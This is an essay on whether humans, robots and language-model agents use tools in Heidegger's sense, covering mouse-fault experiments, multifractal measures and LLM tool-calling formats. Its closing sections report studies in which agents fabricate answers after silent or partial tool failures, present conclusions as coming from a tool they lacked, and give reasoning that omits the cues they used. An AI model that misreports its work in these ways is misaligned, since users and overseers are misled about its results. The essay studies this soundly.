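The first experiment tested for a subtler sign. Nobody moves a mouse perfectly smoothly, and the irregularities can have a pattern over time. If each irregularity is independent of the ones before it, the series is white noise. In many human performances, high values tend to be followed by more high values, over both short and long stretches. Van Orden, Holden and Turvey, in *Self-Organization of Cognitive Performance*, found a pattern of this kind, called pink noise or 1/f noise, in how long people took to react to a signal and to read a word aloud. In pink noise, slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, and halving the frequency doubles the power. Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018), in *The Over-Extended Mind*, compare it to Romanesco broccoli, because a small piece of the series looks like the whole.

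Dotov and colleagues measured the pattern with detrended fluctuation analysis, which works as follows.

1. Convert the record of the hand's sideways position into a record of its acceleration. A player has to push on the mouse to change its motion, so acceleration is the closest thing in the record to what the player is actively doing.
2. Subtract the average and keep a running total of the values. A long run on one side of the average carries the total far from zero, while values that keep switching sides hold it close.
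3. Cut the running total into blocks of n samples each, fit a straight line to each block, and subtract the line. This is the "detrending", and it keeps a steady drift from counting as a fluctuation.
4. Square what is left, average it over all the blocks, and take the square root. The result, F(n), is the typical size of the wobble around the line in a block of length n.
5. Repeat with other block lengths and plot F(n) against n, with both axes logarithmic. If the points fall on a straight line, then F(n) ∝ n^α, and the exponent α is the slope of the line.

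For white noise, α = 0.5, so making the blocks sixteen times longer makes the wobble four times larger, because independent ups and downs partly cancel out. For pink noise, α = 1, and the wobble also grows sixteen times. The power of the series at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, where β = 2α − 1, so α = 1 gives exactly 1/f and α = 0.5 gives equal power at every frequency. Dotov and colleagues count any value clearly above 0.5 as noise of the 1/f type. A value below 0.5 means that a fluctuation in one direction tends to be followed by one in the opposite direction.

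They calculated α for overlapping five-second stretches of each trial. α was above 0.5 while the mouse worked, fell towards 0.5 during the fault, and then recovered. Even during the fault, it stayed just far enough above 0.5 for the difference to be statistically significant, so Meacham and Prado Casanova overstate the result when they write at one point that there was no pink noise during the fault.

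The researchers had hoped for a complete switch to white noise. They argue that the partial drop fits Heidegger's account because a tool that has become unready-to-hand is still in use. That is a fair reading of Heidegger, but a complete drop would presumably also have counted as a success. The method may also have hidden some of the change. The fault lasted three seconds and each stretch lasted five, so every stretch that covered the fault included at least two seconds of a working mouse.

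### From noise to a single system

Dotov and colleagues connect the exponent to Heidegger by distinguishing two kinds of system. In a component-dominant system, each part has a fixed job and passes its results on, as in an assembly line. In an interaction-dominant system, the parts continually change how the others behave, so nobody can work out what one part contributes by studying it alone. Following Van Orden and others, they take pink noise as a sign of interaction dominance. They found pink noise where the hand meets the mouse, and concluded that the player and the mouse formed one interaction-dominant system, which the fault disrupted. They take this as support for the hypothesis of extended cognition, which holds that a cognitive system sometimes includes things outside the body. They equate a tool's being ready-to-hand with its being part of such a system.

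Researchers have long disputed whether pink noise can support this argument. In *The Emergent Coordination of Cognitive Function*, Kello, Beltz and colleagues describe one side as treating it as a by-product of processes in the brain or body, with little relevance to psychology, and the other as treating it as fundamental to how mental and bodily functions arise. Nie and colleagues concede that component-dominant systems can produce 1/f-like noise too. For example, the sum of several processes that don't affect one another, some changing every second, some every ten seconds and some every few minutes, can look like pink noise over a wide range.

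The fall in α during the fault also has a simpler possible explanation. The program created the fault by adding white noise to the pointer's position. A player who tries to correct for random jumps will make more random movements, which will push α towards 0.5. This could happen whether the pointer was part of a joint system with the player or just something the player was chasing across the screen. A non-random fault, such as a mouse that suddenly steered 45 degrees to the left of where it should, would separate the two explanations.

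*Bee-ing In the World*, by Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand, found that losing information raised the exponent, whereas the faulty mouse had lowered it. Ten students wearing virtual reality headsets tried to keep their gaze on a bee as it flew along a curved line. For twelve seconds they could see and hear the bee, for the next twelve they could only hear it, and for twelve more the buzzing gave no clue to its direction. The sound cues then returned, followed by the sight of the bee. The researchers applied detrended fluctuation analysis to the angle between the gaze and the bee, and the average exponents for the five periods were 0.33, 0.52, 0.68, 0.53 and 0.32.

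The two results don't contradict each other, because the bee experiment measured errors in the task and the mouse experiment measured the acceleration of a hand. People who can see the bee correct their errors quickly, so an error in one direction is soon followed by a movement back. When they can't tell where it is, errors last longer. Racz and Valero Cuevas (2013) similarly read exponents below 0.5 as a sign of corrective action and exponents of 0.5 or more as a sign of its absence. On that reading, a high exponent could mean that the person wasn't correcting errors. Nguyen (2019) found that α reflected worsening performance in a tapping task when participants saw their movements after a delay, but still called the relation between such patterns and performance an open question. A researcher therefore can't tell from an exponent of 0.7 alone whether a person is coping well or badly.

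Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues also object to the idea that a fault breaks the system apart. When the pointer jumps, a player moves the mouse to find out what is wrong, much as someone who can't locate the bee turns their head to search. The interaction changes but doesn't end. Dotov and colleagues had already said something similar, that the interaction becomes less complex but doesn't shrink, so the two groups disagree less than they seem to. The objection counts against saying that the mouse drops out of the system, but only weakly against saying that it becomes unready-to-hand, since Heidegger's carpenter is also still working when she finds the hammer too heavy.

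### A range of exponents

Nie and colleagues tried to repair the argument by reanalysing the movements from the first experiment. A single α describes a series adequately only if large and small fluctuations grow with block length at the same rate. In a multifractal series they grow at different rates, so the series has a range of exponents, and researchers measure the width of that range. One way to do this is to raise the fluctuation in each block to a power q before averaging. A large positive q gives most of the weight to the blocks with the largest fluctuations, and a negative q gives it to those with the smallest. Nie and colleagues used a related method based on wavelets, which are short wave-shaped functions used to pick out fluctuations of a chosen size. They argue that a multifractal pattern is much harder to explain without interaction dominance than 1/f noise is.

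| Measure | Before the fault | During the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent α | Above 0.5 | Lower, but still just above 0.5 | Back to its earlier level |
| Counting rate | Normal | Much slower | Back to its earlier level |
| Multifractal width | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.199 |

The width fell during the fault, as they had predicted, but it also stayed down after the mouse worked again, which they had not predicted. They suggest that the fault had been taxing, and compare their result with heart conditions that only multifractal analysis can detect. But if a narrow width means that the tool is unready-to-hand, the players were still struggling with the mouse after it was working again, while α and the counting rate both suggest that they weren't. At least one of these measures must reflect something else, and tiredness is an obvious candidate. Nie and colleagues found no change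 from one trial to the next, which is evidence against tiredness building up over the session, but not within a single minute. The reanalysis used the same six people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

*Tool Embodiment Is Reflected in Movement Multifractal Nonlinearity* (Pratviel, Deschodt-Arsac and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment in which 74 students herded three sheep on a screen, 38 with a mouse and 36 by sliding a bare hand across the table while cameras tracked it. Each student played five rounds of 70 seconds. An Apple Watch, fixed inside the mouse or on the back of the hand, recorded acceleration 100 times a second.

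They added a check that the earlier studies lacked. For every recording, they generated 40 artificial series with nearly the same mixture of fast and slow fluctuations, but scrambled the timing between them. If the real recording has a wider range of exponents than its scrambled copies, the extra width must come from how fluctuations at different time scales line up. The researchers take this as a sign that processes at those scales interact. The real series passed this test in 187 of 190 rounds with the mouse and 174 of 180 with the hand. The range was also clearly wider with the mouse, although the two groups scored about equally well.

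Pratviel and colleagues conclude that the students had embodied the mouse, and suggest that the wider range reflects a richer set of interactions in a system that now includes the mouse. The test rules out some simple explanations. But nearly every recording passed, and the experiment had no condition in which the mouse worked badly, so it doesn't show that the test could identify a tool that somebody had failed to embody. The comparison with the hand is also awkward. If the hand is the standard for full embodiment, an embodied mouse should match it, and it isn't obvious why a wider range than the hand's should count as success. Sliding a mouse also differs physically from sliding a gloved hand, and that difference alone might affect the acceleration.

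The experiment in *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems* (Favela, Amon and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to Merleau-Ponty's example of the blind man. Participants stood 76 centimetres from a doorway with sliding panels and judged whether they could walk through without turning their shoulders. In two of the three conditions, they wore blindfolds and explored the opening with either a wooden rod about 120 centimetres long or the Enactive Torch, a handheld device that measures distance and vibrates more strongly against the wrist when a surface is near. Their hand movements had the self-similar pattern with both tools. In earlier work with the same task, people judged the doorway more accurately with the two tools than by sight, though they felt less confident in their judgments.

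None of these participants had experience with handheld mobility aids such as crutches. On Merleau-Ponty's account, a beginner needs practice to incorporate a cane. If the self-similar pattern appears within a few trials, then either people incorporate a rod much faster than he thought, or the pattern doesn't depend on incorporation. Favela and colleagues say that one kind of self-similarity isn't enough to show that a person and a tool form a single system, which is why they combined three analyses. But all three use data from the same hand movements, so they could share a weakness.

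In *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand*, Dotov, Nie and colleagues (2017) used the faulty mouse again, with a stronger fault. Players performed worse, the multifractal measure fell, and they were better at remembering features irrelevant to the task. The memory result is the most interesting in this line of research, because noticing what doesn't matter to the task is close to what Heidegger meant by encountering something as present-at-hand. The players were still trying to herd the target, though, so "unready-to-hand" is probably the better description. Signs of stress were less reliable. Meacham and Prado Casanova report that in related work by the same group, breathing, heart rate and skin conductance all rose when the mouse failed, but the 2017 paper concludes that the transition doesn't necessarily produce a stress response.

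Researchers have since brought the measure into the design of computer interfaces. In the abstract of a 2020 talk at the University of Oslo, Dan Bennett, then a doctoral student, said that multifractal patterns in mouse and keyboard use can predict how engaged people are with a task, and even readiness-to-hand. On his web page *Dynamical Measures of Control*, which lists his 2022 paper "Multifractal Mice", he notes that such methods often need only the signals that keyboards, mice and game controllers already produce. The page also lists a paper that uses multifractality in typing as a marker of fatigue. Whether fatigue or readiness-to-hand has changed may not matter much to a designer who wants to know when somebody is having trouble, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to show that a tool has become part of a user.

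### Rakes and grippers

Brain recordings offer a different kind of outward sign. In 1996 Atsushi Iriki and his colleagues published a study of macaques trained to pull in food with a rake. They recorded from neurons in the parietal cortex that respond both to a touch on the hand and to things seen near it. After the monkey had used the rake for a few minutes, some of these neurons also responded to things seen near the rake. When the monkey kept holding the rake without using it, the area these neurons responded to shrank back to the hand.

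This last finding separates using a tool from merely touching it, which the mouse experiments couldn't do. It supports the scientific notion of a body schema as a map that the brain updates. It is weaker evidence about what the monkey experienced. A rival explanation is that a monkey raking in food attends to the end of the rake and the neurons follow its attention. *Mice move smoothly* (Janczyk, Pfister and Kunde, 2013), which cites Iriki's work, reports a sign of skilled tool use that can be detected without electrodes. Varying an irrelevant feature of an object affected how people perceived the object but not how they acted on it with a computer mouse.

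Researchers who train machines have mostly asked whether they can solve a problem with a tool. In *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (2019), Wenke and colleagues borrowed the trap-tube task from animal research, in which an animal must use a stick to get food out of a tube without losing it down a trap. They trained simulated agents on one version of the task and tested them on altered versions to see which kinds of change they could handle. This is a good test of how far a skill carries over, but an agent could do well on every version without the stick having any special place in its processing.

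*Deep Active Visual Attention for Real-Time Robot Motion Generation* (Hiruma et al., 2022) describes a neural network that controls a robot arm and selects parts of the camera image to attend to during a task. One of the network's points of attention followed the gripper when the robot picked up an object, and followed the tool when the robot used one to drag an object. The robot also worked with tools that weren't in its training data. The researchers compared this to tool-body assimilation, in which people treat a tool in the hand as an extension of the body.

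Like Pengi, the network tracks a role, something like the-thing-I-am-moving-the-object-with, but it learned this role in training rather than getting it from a programmer. The gripper and the tool take the same place in the control of movement, which is some evidence of shared structure with Merleau-Ponty's account. The result fits Heidegger's account less well. In his workshop the hammer withdraws and the carpenter attends to the boards, whereas the evidence that the robot has assimilated the tool is that its attention stays on the tool. "Attention" has a different meaning here, since in the network it is only a way of selecting parts of an image. Even so, a researcher who treated looking away from the tool as the mark of skilled use would get the wrong answer for this robot.

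Robots can also learn a model of their own bodies. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, trained a network on video of robots making random movements. For each point on the robot, the network predicts how that point would move if the motor commands changed slightly. It would model a stick clamped in the gripper as part of the robot, just as it does the gripper, provided that the training videos included the stick. Being able to predict how a thing will move in response to one's own commands is probably necessary for taking it into the body schema, but on Merleau-Ponty's account it is not enough. A beginner can predict a cane's movements fairly well while still feeling a stick in the palm.

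### Where a learning agent ends

To ask whether a tool has become part of a machine, a researcher has to decide where the machine ends. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain reward, appears to settle this by definition. At each step the system, called the agent, receives information about the current state, chooses an action, then receives a reward and a new state. Everything the agent interacts with in this way is its environment. In their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. They usually include a robot's motors and joints, and would include an animal's muscles and skeleton.

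This way of drawing the line between agent and environment puts the carpenter's arm on the same side as her hammer. The line can also move. Suppose a network sends voltages to the motors of a robot arm that is holding a hammer. The arm and the hammer are then both part of the environment. If an engineer adds a lower-level controller that works out the voltages, the network only has to specify where the head of the hammer should go. If we count the controller as part of the agent, moving the hammer becomes one of the agent's basic actions, much as moving a hand is for a person, even though the hammer hasn't changed and the robot may make exactly the same movements. Because the boundary is a choice about how to describe the problem, checking which side a tool is on can't show whether it has been taken up. The test would be whether the trained network deals with the tool in the same way as it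 deals with the arm.

### A test on a trained agent

An experiment modelled on the faulty mouse could test this. Researchers could train a network to control a simulated arm that uses a stick to push a puck towards a moving target. In the middle of a trial, the stick would swivel thirty degrees in the gripper, stay there for three seconds and swivel back. This change is abrupt but not random, so it avoids the difficulty with the jumping pointer. The network would need some memory of the preceding moments. If it responded only to the present frame, it could register where the stick was but not that the stick had moved from where it should be.

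Comparison with other disturbances would matter as much as the fault itself.

| What changes for three seconds | What the comparison is for |
|---|---|
| The stick swivels in the gripper | This is the fault in the tool |
| The puck becomes heavier, making the task about equally hard | It separates a faulty tool from a harder task |
| One joint of the arm responds weakly | It shows whether the network treats the stick like the arm |
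| Nothing | It shows how much the movements vary anyway |

*The Relation Between Complexity and Resilient Motor Performance* offers a useful model for the timing. Its participants moved back and forth between two boxes for ten minutes without interference, then faced five minutes of either brief or prolonged disturbances. Researchers could likewise record the agent's undisturbed movements first, then track how its errors grow during a fault and how long they take to disappear. They should also look for errors in the opposite direction when the stick swivels back. Such errors would show that the agent had adjusted to the crooked stick and had to readjust, rather than merely correcting each error as it arose.

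The exponent α would be less informative here than in people. A simulated arm has no tremor, and any randomness in its movement comes from the programmer or from how the network chooses its actions. The counting task doesn't transfer easily either. People count more slowly because attention is limited, but a network might handle the two tasks with separate parts. A better test would be to alter the activity inside the network that carries information about the stick and measure how much the motor commands change. If the network has the structure Heidegger described, this information should matter in smooth use only for working out where the tip is. During the fault, the stick's angle should begin to affect the motor commands in other ways. For instance, the agent might make small movements that don't help move the puck but reveal how the stick is sitting in the gripper. It should still be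 heading for the same target throughout.

The researchers should run the same test on a simple controller that has no learning or memory and always moves the tip of the stick towards the puck. It would probably recover from the swivel quite well, so recovery alone is weak evidence of skilled tool use. If the controller shows any effect as strongly as the trained network does, that effect is not a sign of skilled tool use.

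If the network passed and the simple controller failed, that would be good evidence of shared structure. It would not show that the network pushed pucks for the sake of a way of living, or that it experienced the stick. Whether outward signs could ever be enough without experience is a separate dispute. A failure by the network would be harder to interpret. An agent that had trained with thousands of swivelling sticks might adjust so quickly that no measurement showed a disturbance. The researchers would then have to work out whether it was too skilled for the fault to matter or had never treated the stick as anything in particular.

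## Does a language model use its software tools as a carpenter uses a hammer?

A language model that works only through text leaves a written log of every request it makes to a tool and every result it gets back. Researchers can study this log, though the model has no arm to disturb and no hand movements to record. Whether it uses tools in Heidegger's sense depends on what happens in its exchanges with them, so it helps to follow one exchange from start to finish.

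### Totalling the March invoices

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a model what her firm owes its suppliers for March. The invoices are in a spreadsheet, and a developer has given the model a tool that adds up columns. (The case is invented, but the format is the one that the company Anthropic documents for its model Claude.)

1. The developer defines the tool. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a definition has a name, a description and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. Here the name is sum_column, the description is "Adds up the numbers in one column of a spreadsheet", and the inputs are a file and a column. Anthropic's software puts the definition into the model's context, which is all the text the model has to go on when it predicts what comes next.
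2. The model reads the definition along with the bookkeeper's question and writes a request. It names sum_column, gives march.xlsx as the file and Amount as the column, and stops.
3. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, reads the request, opens the file and adds up the column. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model runs nothing itself. It never receives the tool's code, only the schema and the result.
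4. The harness adds the result to the context. The model carries on from there and tells the bookkeeper the total.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same flow for the company's models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as the model and the harness together.

Now suppose the spreadsheet has no column called Amount. The harness returns a result marked as an error: "No column named Amount. Columns: Date, Supplier, Net, VAT, Gross." The model writes a second request for Gross and gets a total. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* says that Claude normally retries an invalid request two or three times, with corrections, before apologising to the user.

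The model chose Gross even though the error message lists three columns of money without indicating which one to use. Net leaves out the tax and VAT is only the tax, so a firm that wants to know what it owes needs Gross. A fixed instruction to try again would have sent Amount again or gone through the columns in order. The model still had the bookkeeper's question in its context and used it to correct the error, whereas Pengi kept no record of what it had been about to do.

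### Shakeri's argument from attention

According to Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, none of this is skilled use in Heidegger's sense. The argument starts from the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A step called attention then updates each vector using the others:

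Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The network calculates a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, and the matrices Q, K and V hold these for all the tokens. To update a token's vector, the network compares the token's query with every key by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. It divides the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key, to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's new vector is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. When the model is about to write the column name in its second request, "Gross" in the error message might get a weight of 0.6 and "Supplier" a weight of 0.02.

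Shakeri argues that attention treats tokens as objects with measurable properties, and so works only in the present-at-hand mode. Transformers run many attention calculations in parallel, each with its own learned standard of relevance. Shakeri doesn't think this helps, because the network merges the results into a single vector space where everything can be compared with everything else. Elsewhere, Shakeri discusses Andrej Karpathy's proposal for a small core model that would look facts up with tools instead of storing them. Shakeri calls such tool use entirely present-at-hand, because people are their past and don't query it, whereas the core model would have a library to consult but no history.

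It is unclear how strong a claim Shakeri is making. Shakeri presents the whole reading as an interpretive mapping and denies any strict identity between machine operations and human existence. That makes the reading an analogy, the weakest of the three kinds of claim, and it can't rule out a rival analogy on which sum_column is ready-to-hand. Yet Shakeri seems to use words like "exclusively" and "entirely" to rule that out, and also thinks that a machine's lack of mortality explains some of its failures.

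If the argument is meant as more than an analogy, it would also apply to the carpenter. A neuroscientist could describe her brain as a set of firing rates and connection strengths, but that wouldn't show that she encounters her hammer as an object with properties. Heidegger was describing how the hammer figures in a person's activity. To learn how sum_column figures in the model's activity, we have to look at what the model does with it over the whole task, not just at the arithmetic of a single step.

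The tokens that name a tool are distinct from the tool itself. The characters "sum_column" name the spreadsheet tool, roughly as the word "hammer" names a hammer, so a model could treat that name as an object without treating the tool as one.

Attention weights also make poor examples of present-at-hand properties. A hammer weighs 900 grams whatever the job, whereas the weight a token gets depends on the other tokens and on what the model is writing. If the bookkeeper had asked how much tax the firm had paid, more of the weight should go to "VAT". Shakeri recognises that attention makes relevance relative, but objects that it puts everything on one scale. Heidegger similarly allowed that the relations among things in a workshop could be written out as a formal system, but warned that this would flatten them. His warning is about what a formal description leaves out, so it also applies to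 a formal description of the carpenter's workshop.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that people who look inside a language model have to bring in simplifying concepts of their own, and can then mistake these for the model's. Both sides could make this mistake, since "objects with properties" may be one such concept, and so might "ready-to-hand" if someone found a pattern in the vectors and gave it that name. The better test is to change the vectors and see how the model's work changes, as with the stick in the simulated arm.

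### Does writing code make the tool withdraw?

*Code-Mediated Tool Use* (2025), an essay on a company's website, accepts that the direct call in the invoice example is present-at-hand, because the model has to pick a tool from a list, study its schema and fill in the inputs. But it argues that the tool is ready-to-hand when the model instead writes a short program that opens the file, adds up the Gross column and prints the total. Its reason is that the model is then thinking about the invoices in a programming language it knows well, and the file-reading function is just part of what it is writing.

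The essay also claims that models succeed more often when they write code, but gives no measurements. By its own account, its author is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which mostly calls tools directly. The idea may still be right, but evidence about performance has to come from elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, recommends code for a more practical reason. Some agents have hundreds or thousands of tools, connected through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Loading every definition at the start and passing every intermediate result through the context makes these agents slower and more expensive. If the bookkeeper wanted a total for the whole year, twelve direct calls would put twelve results into the context, while a program could add them up and return one number. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Anthropic's Code Execution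 Article*, reports Anthropic's figure of a reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. We can explain that reduction without a theory of how the model encounters its tools. In a small test with an older model, reported in AIMultiple's *Code execution with MCP*, code used 78.5% fewer input tokens than direct calls, but both methods succeeded on every query. The queries may have been too easy to show a difference, but the result doesn't support the claim that code works better.

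The essay's argument also assumes, without justification, that a model attends to a tool whenever the tool's description is in its context. A workshop might have a label under every hook, but a carpenter who knew her tools would never read them. In the technical sense of "attention", a model attends to everything in its context, because softmax gives every token some weight. The more relevant question is how far the description guides the work. Researchers could test this by rewording or removing the description of sum_column without changing the tool. If the model still wrote the same request, it wasn't relying on the description. Writing code doesn't eliminate descriptions either. As Miessler understands Anthropic's proposal, the agent finds out how a tool works before writing the program that uses it.

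Training makes a clearer difference. Anthropic publishes schemas for a few common tools, such as those for editing files and running commands, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful uses of them. According to the company, Claude is less likely to get a call wrong with these tools than with a developer's own versions, and it handles failed calls better. In an older format, described in Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, the prompt had to explain how to write a call. Microsoft's *Understanding OpenAI functions* notes that only some OpenAI models have been trained to call functions.

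A model using a practised tool and a new one that does the same job is a little like Merleau-Ponty's typist at her own keyboard and at one with the keys rearranged. Claude calls its practised tools directly. If practice makes a tool withdraw from attention, then a familiar call should be closer to the carpenter's hammer than an unfamiliar function in a program. In response to the training explanation, the essay argues that the difference between code and calls would persist however much training a model had, but it offers no test of this. The evidence from training is also limited, since a calculator is reliable without any practice.

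What a model writes before it calls a tool is not enough to settle the question, because a change of settings can remove every mention of the tool from the log. Many models write out some reasoning first, and the essay illustrates direct calling with an imagined example in which that reasoning includes a question about what tools are available. But developers can also force a call, and according to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, Claude then writes no reasoning before the call, even if somebody asks for it.

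A model's written reasoning, when there is any, is an imperfect record of what led to the tool call. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) cites research showing that a model's explanation can justify an answer without mentioning the cue that produced it, and that reasoning models, which write at length before answering, name the hints they used only part of the time. We therefore can't conclude that sum_column has withdrawn just because a log never mentions it, or that the processing centred on the tool because the log is full of remarks about its schema.

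### A web of purposes learned from text

None of this explains how the model came to request Gross. It most likely learned to do so from its training text. People who write about invoices also write about suppliers, due dates, late fees, tax returns and firms that run out of money, and a model that learns to predict such text learns how these things are related.

Several writers have connected this with Heidegger's web of equipment. In *Should We Fear Large Language Models?*, Zhang (2024) distinguishes two kinds of link between words. Some links reflect what a thing is used for, and these shift with context: a tree is lumber to a builder and shade to someone walking in a park. Zhang matches these with the ready-to-hand, and matches links that describe a thing apart from any use with the present-at-hand. In Zhang's view, a model learns both kinds from the statistics of language, which contradicts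 Shakeri's claim that it learns only the present-at-hand.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, agree that models inherit something, and write that models are fluent because they exploit "the sediment of human worldhood encoded in language". But they call the inherited relations "flat". They argue that tokens in a transformer refer only to other tokens, with no sense of time, mood or care to ground them. As an example, they ask how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, who died nearly nineteen centuries before Galileo was born. A model may answer with a fluent story because both names often occur near words about philosophy and the heavens.

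They concede that newer models are less likely to be fooled by this, but attribute the improvement to filters added to an unchanged architecture. That makes flatness hard to test, because wrong answers count as evidence for it while right answers are credited to the filters. Some of their other examples are out of date. They wrote that a model often fails to see why a television won't turn on after someone has spilled coffee on the remote control, but current models explain this without difficulty.

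Tool use is an awkward case for Ackermann and Emanuilov's account. When the model calls a tool to read the Amount column, it stops generating until the tool returns text that the model didn't write. The reply that there is no such column depends on the file, so fluency alone couldn't have produced it reliably. They also hold that a transformer can't defer or decline, because it must always produce another token. But the next tokens can be "I couldn't get the total", and agents often write something like that when their tools fail.

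The web of relations that the model inherits from text connects sum_column to invoices, suppliers and tax. This gives the tool a fuller context than a record with the line "function: adding" would, and a fuller one than Dreyfus allowed the chimpanzee's stick. It is therefore reasonable to argue that the model shares some of the structure Heidegger found in a workshop. But the argument doesn't cover the final purpose in that structure. A bookkeeper totals the invoices so that the firm can pay its suppliers, and does it properly for the sake of being a bookkeeper. Learning from text how bookkeepers live doesn't make bookkeeping the model's own way of living.

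### When researchers break the tools

In 2026 several research groups deliberately broke the tools language models were using. They wanted to make agents more dependable, but their results also bear on Heidegger's claim that a tool appears differently to its user when it fails.

Kraishan gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, managing files and trading shares, and inserted one of four faults in each trial. Three of the faults produced an error message because the tool timed out, was missing or had a renamed input. With the fourth, which was silent, the tool appeared to work but returned a believable wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent. Another language model, which didn't know which trials contained faults, judged from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

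Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a silent fault. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, which is the baseline for comparison. The rates for the three kinds of error message were within one percentage point of each other, although the errors call for quite different repairs. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error signal than to the content of the result. The judge saw only what the agent wrote, so an agent that registered a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

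Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran an experiment close to the invoice example. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files and databases, and graded the answers from 2,100 runs with faults. In one case a tool returned only half the rows of a revenue table, and the agent reported a total of 32,000 instead of 48,750. Agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned partial data, but in only 15.3% when the operating system refused them access to a file. In 78.1% of the refused-access runs, they reported the failure honestly. Agents usually invented answers because they accepted the faulty data at first sight. Those that retried a visibly failing call three or more times mostly reported the failure.

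In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had a model ask a tool for an exact value, such as a bank balance, and the tool always returned something unusable. When the result was marked as an error, the model never misled the user about it. When the result was marked as fine but had the word "REDACTED" in place of the value, the model misled the user 45.3% of the time, usually by giving an answer the result couldn't support. The rate across all types of failure was 14.10%, and it fell to 0.87% when the researchers added one sentence telling the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked.

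Kraishan also tried adding an instruction to check briefly whether each result was as expected, but it made no difference. This is compatible with Sethi and colleagues' finding, because the wrong values in Kraishan's experiment looked correct. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, the value was usually missing or visibly damaged, so a model that had to declare success or failure had evidence to judge by.

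The main results come from small or older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates for the best current models are probably lower. The contrast between open and silent faults is more likely to persist in newer models. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, partial data led to more invented answers than any other fault for every agent they tested.

### Is it a breakdown in Heidegger's sense?

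The three kinds of workshop trouble Heidegger describes have rough counterparts in these experiments. The last row of the table shows a case he doesn't discuss.

| Trouble in the workshop | Closest fault for an agent | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| The hammer is too heavy for the trim | An input has a new name, so the tool rejects the request | Treated it as a problem in 91.2% of trials (Kraishan) |
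| The hammer is missing from its hook | The tool is no longer available | Treated it as a problem in 91.2% of trials, but reached the usual end state in only 39.9% (Kraishan) |
| A stack of timber blocks the wall | The system refuses access to a file | Reported the failure honestly in 78.1% of runs and got the right answer in 6.6% (Kaynar and colleagues) |
| A worn tape measure reads short | The tool returns a believable wrong value | Treated it as a problem in 58.8% of trials (Kraishan) |

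In Kraishan's study, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time even without a fault, and a missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered that figure. Some agents deal with a missing tool much as a carpenter would. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 named the tool it lacked and gave the user three options. In another case, unlike a carpenter who knows she is using a mallet in place of a hammer, Gemini 3 Flash used different tools and reported its conclusions as if they came from the required one.

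*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) instructs the model to check before starting whether its tools are sufficient, and to stop if they aren't. This way of testing for missing tools fits Heidegger's account less well, because his carpenter doesn't check her tools first and discovers that the hammer is gone when she reaches for it.

After an error message, agents often show the pattern of the unready-to-hand. The agent keeps the same task, but details of the tool that didn't matter before begin to matter, and it looks for another way to finish. *Bench2Robust* (2026) sorts failures by whether the agent can retry, has to switch tools or can no longer succeed, and a carpenter without her hammer faces the same three possibilities. In the invoice example, the column names don't matter until the first request fails, and then the whole repair depends on them.

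A carpenter discovers that a hammer is too heavy from the way the job is going, but a language model agent can rely largely on error messages to detect problems with its software tools. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, point out that software reports its failures because of decades of engineering that had nothing to do with AI agents. When they connected a language model to a robot, they no longer had these reports. Nothing indicated whether a closed gripper was holding the cup, for example, so they had to build a separate evaluator to judge each action.

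Better messages help agents further. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) presents a method that attaches a note to a faulty result, describing the fault and listing tools that might help. On ToolMaze, a set of tasks with faulty tools, the note raised the success rate from 10.9% to 28.1%. A blog post, Monomorphic's *How one might develop a Heideggerian AI that uses software equipment*, similarly proposes that software should "break down well" for both people and AI, meaning that when it fails, it should show enough of its inner structure for the user to repair it. The list of column names in the invoice example does this on a small scale.

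Silent faults are therefore the better test, because the agent has to find them by itself. A carpenter with a worn tape measure finds out when the board doesn't fit the gap. A wrong total from a software tool looks like a right one, so the model can catch it only by comparing it with something else it knows, such as the number of invoices. Kraishan's agents sometimes did this. For example, they noticed that a car's fuel level was higher than its tank could hold.

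An ordinary program with a rule for handling each type of error would catch every error message and miss every believable wrong value. The 91.3% figure in Kraishan's study is therefore weak evidence of anything like Heidegger's breakdown. The 32-point gap between silent faults and trials where nothing was wrong is better evidence, because when a fault was silent the agents were responding to a result that didn't fit the situation.

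The silent faults that agents missed are harder to interpret. A busy bookkeeper might also accept a total that left out half the invoices, and Kraishan compares the agents to human operators who trust a machine because its output looks normal. Relying on a tool without inspecting it is part of what Heidegger meant by the ready-to-hand. However, a program that passes a number along doesn't inspect it either, so we can't infer from a missed fault whether an agent was relying on the tool in Heidegger's sense or only passing along its output.

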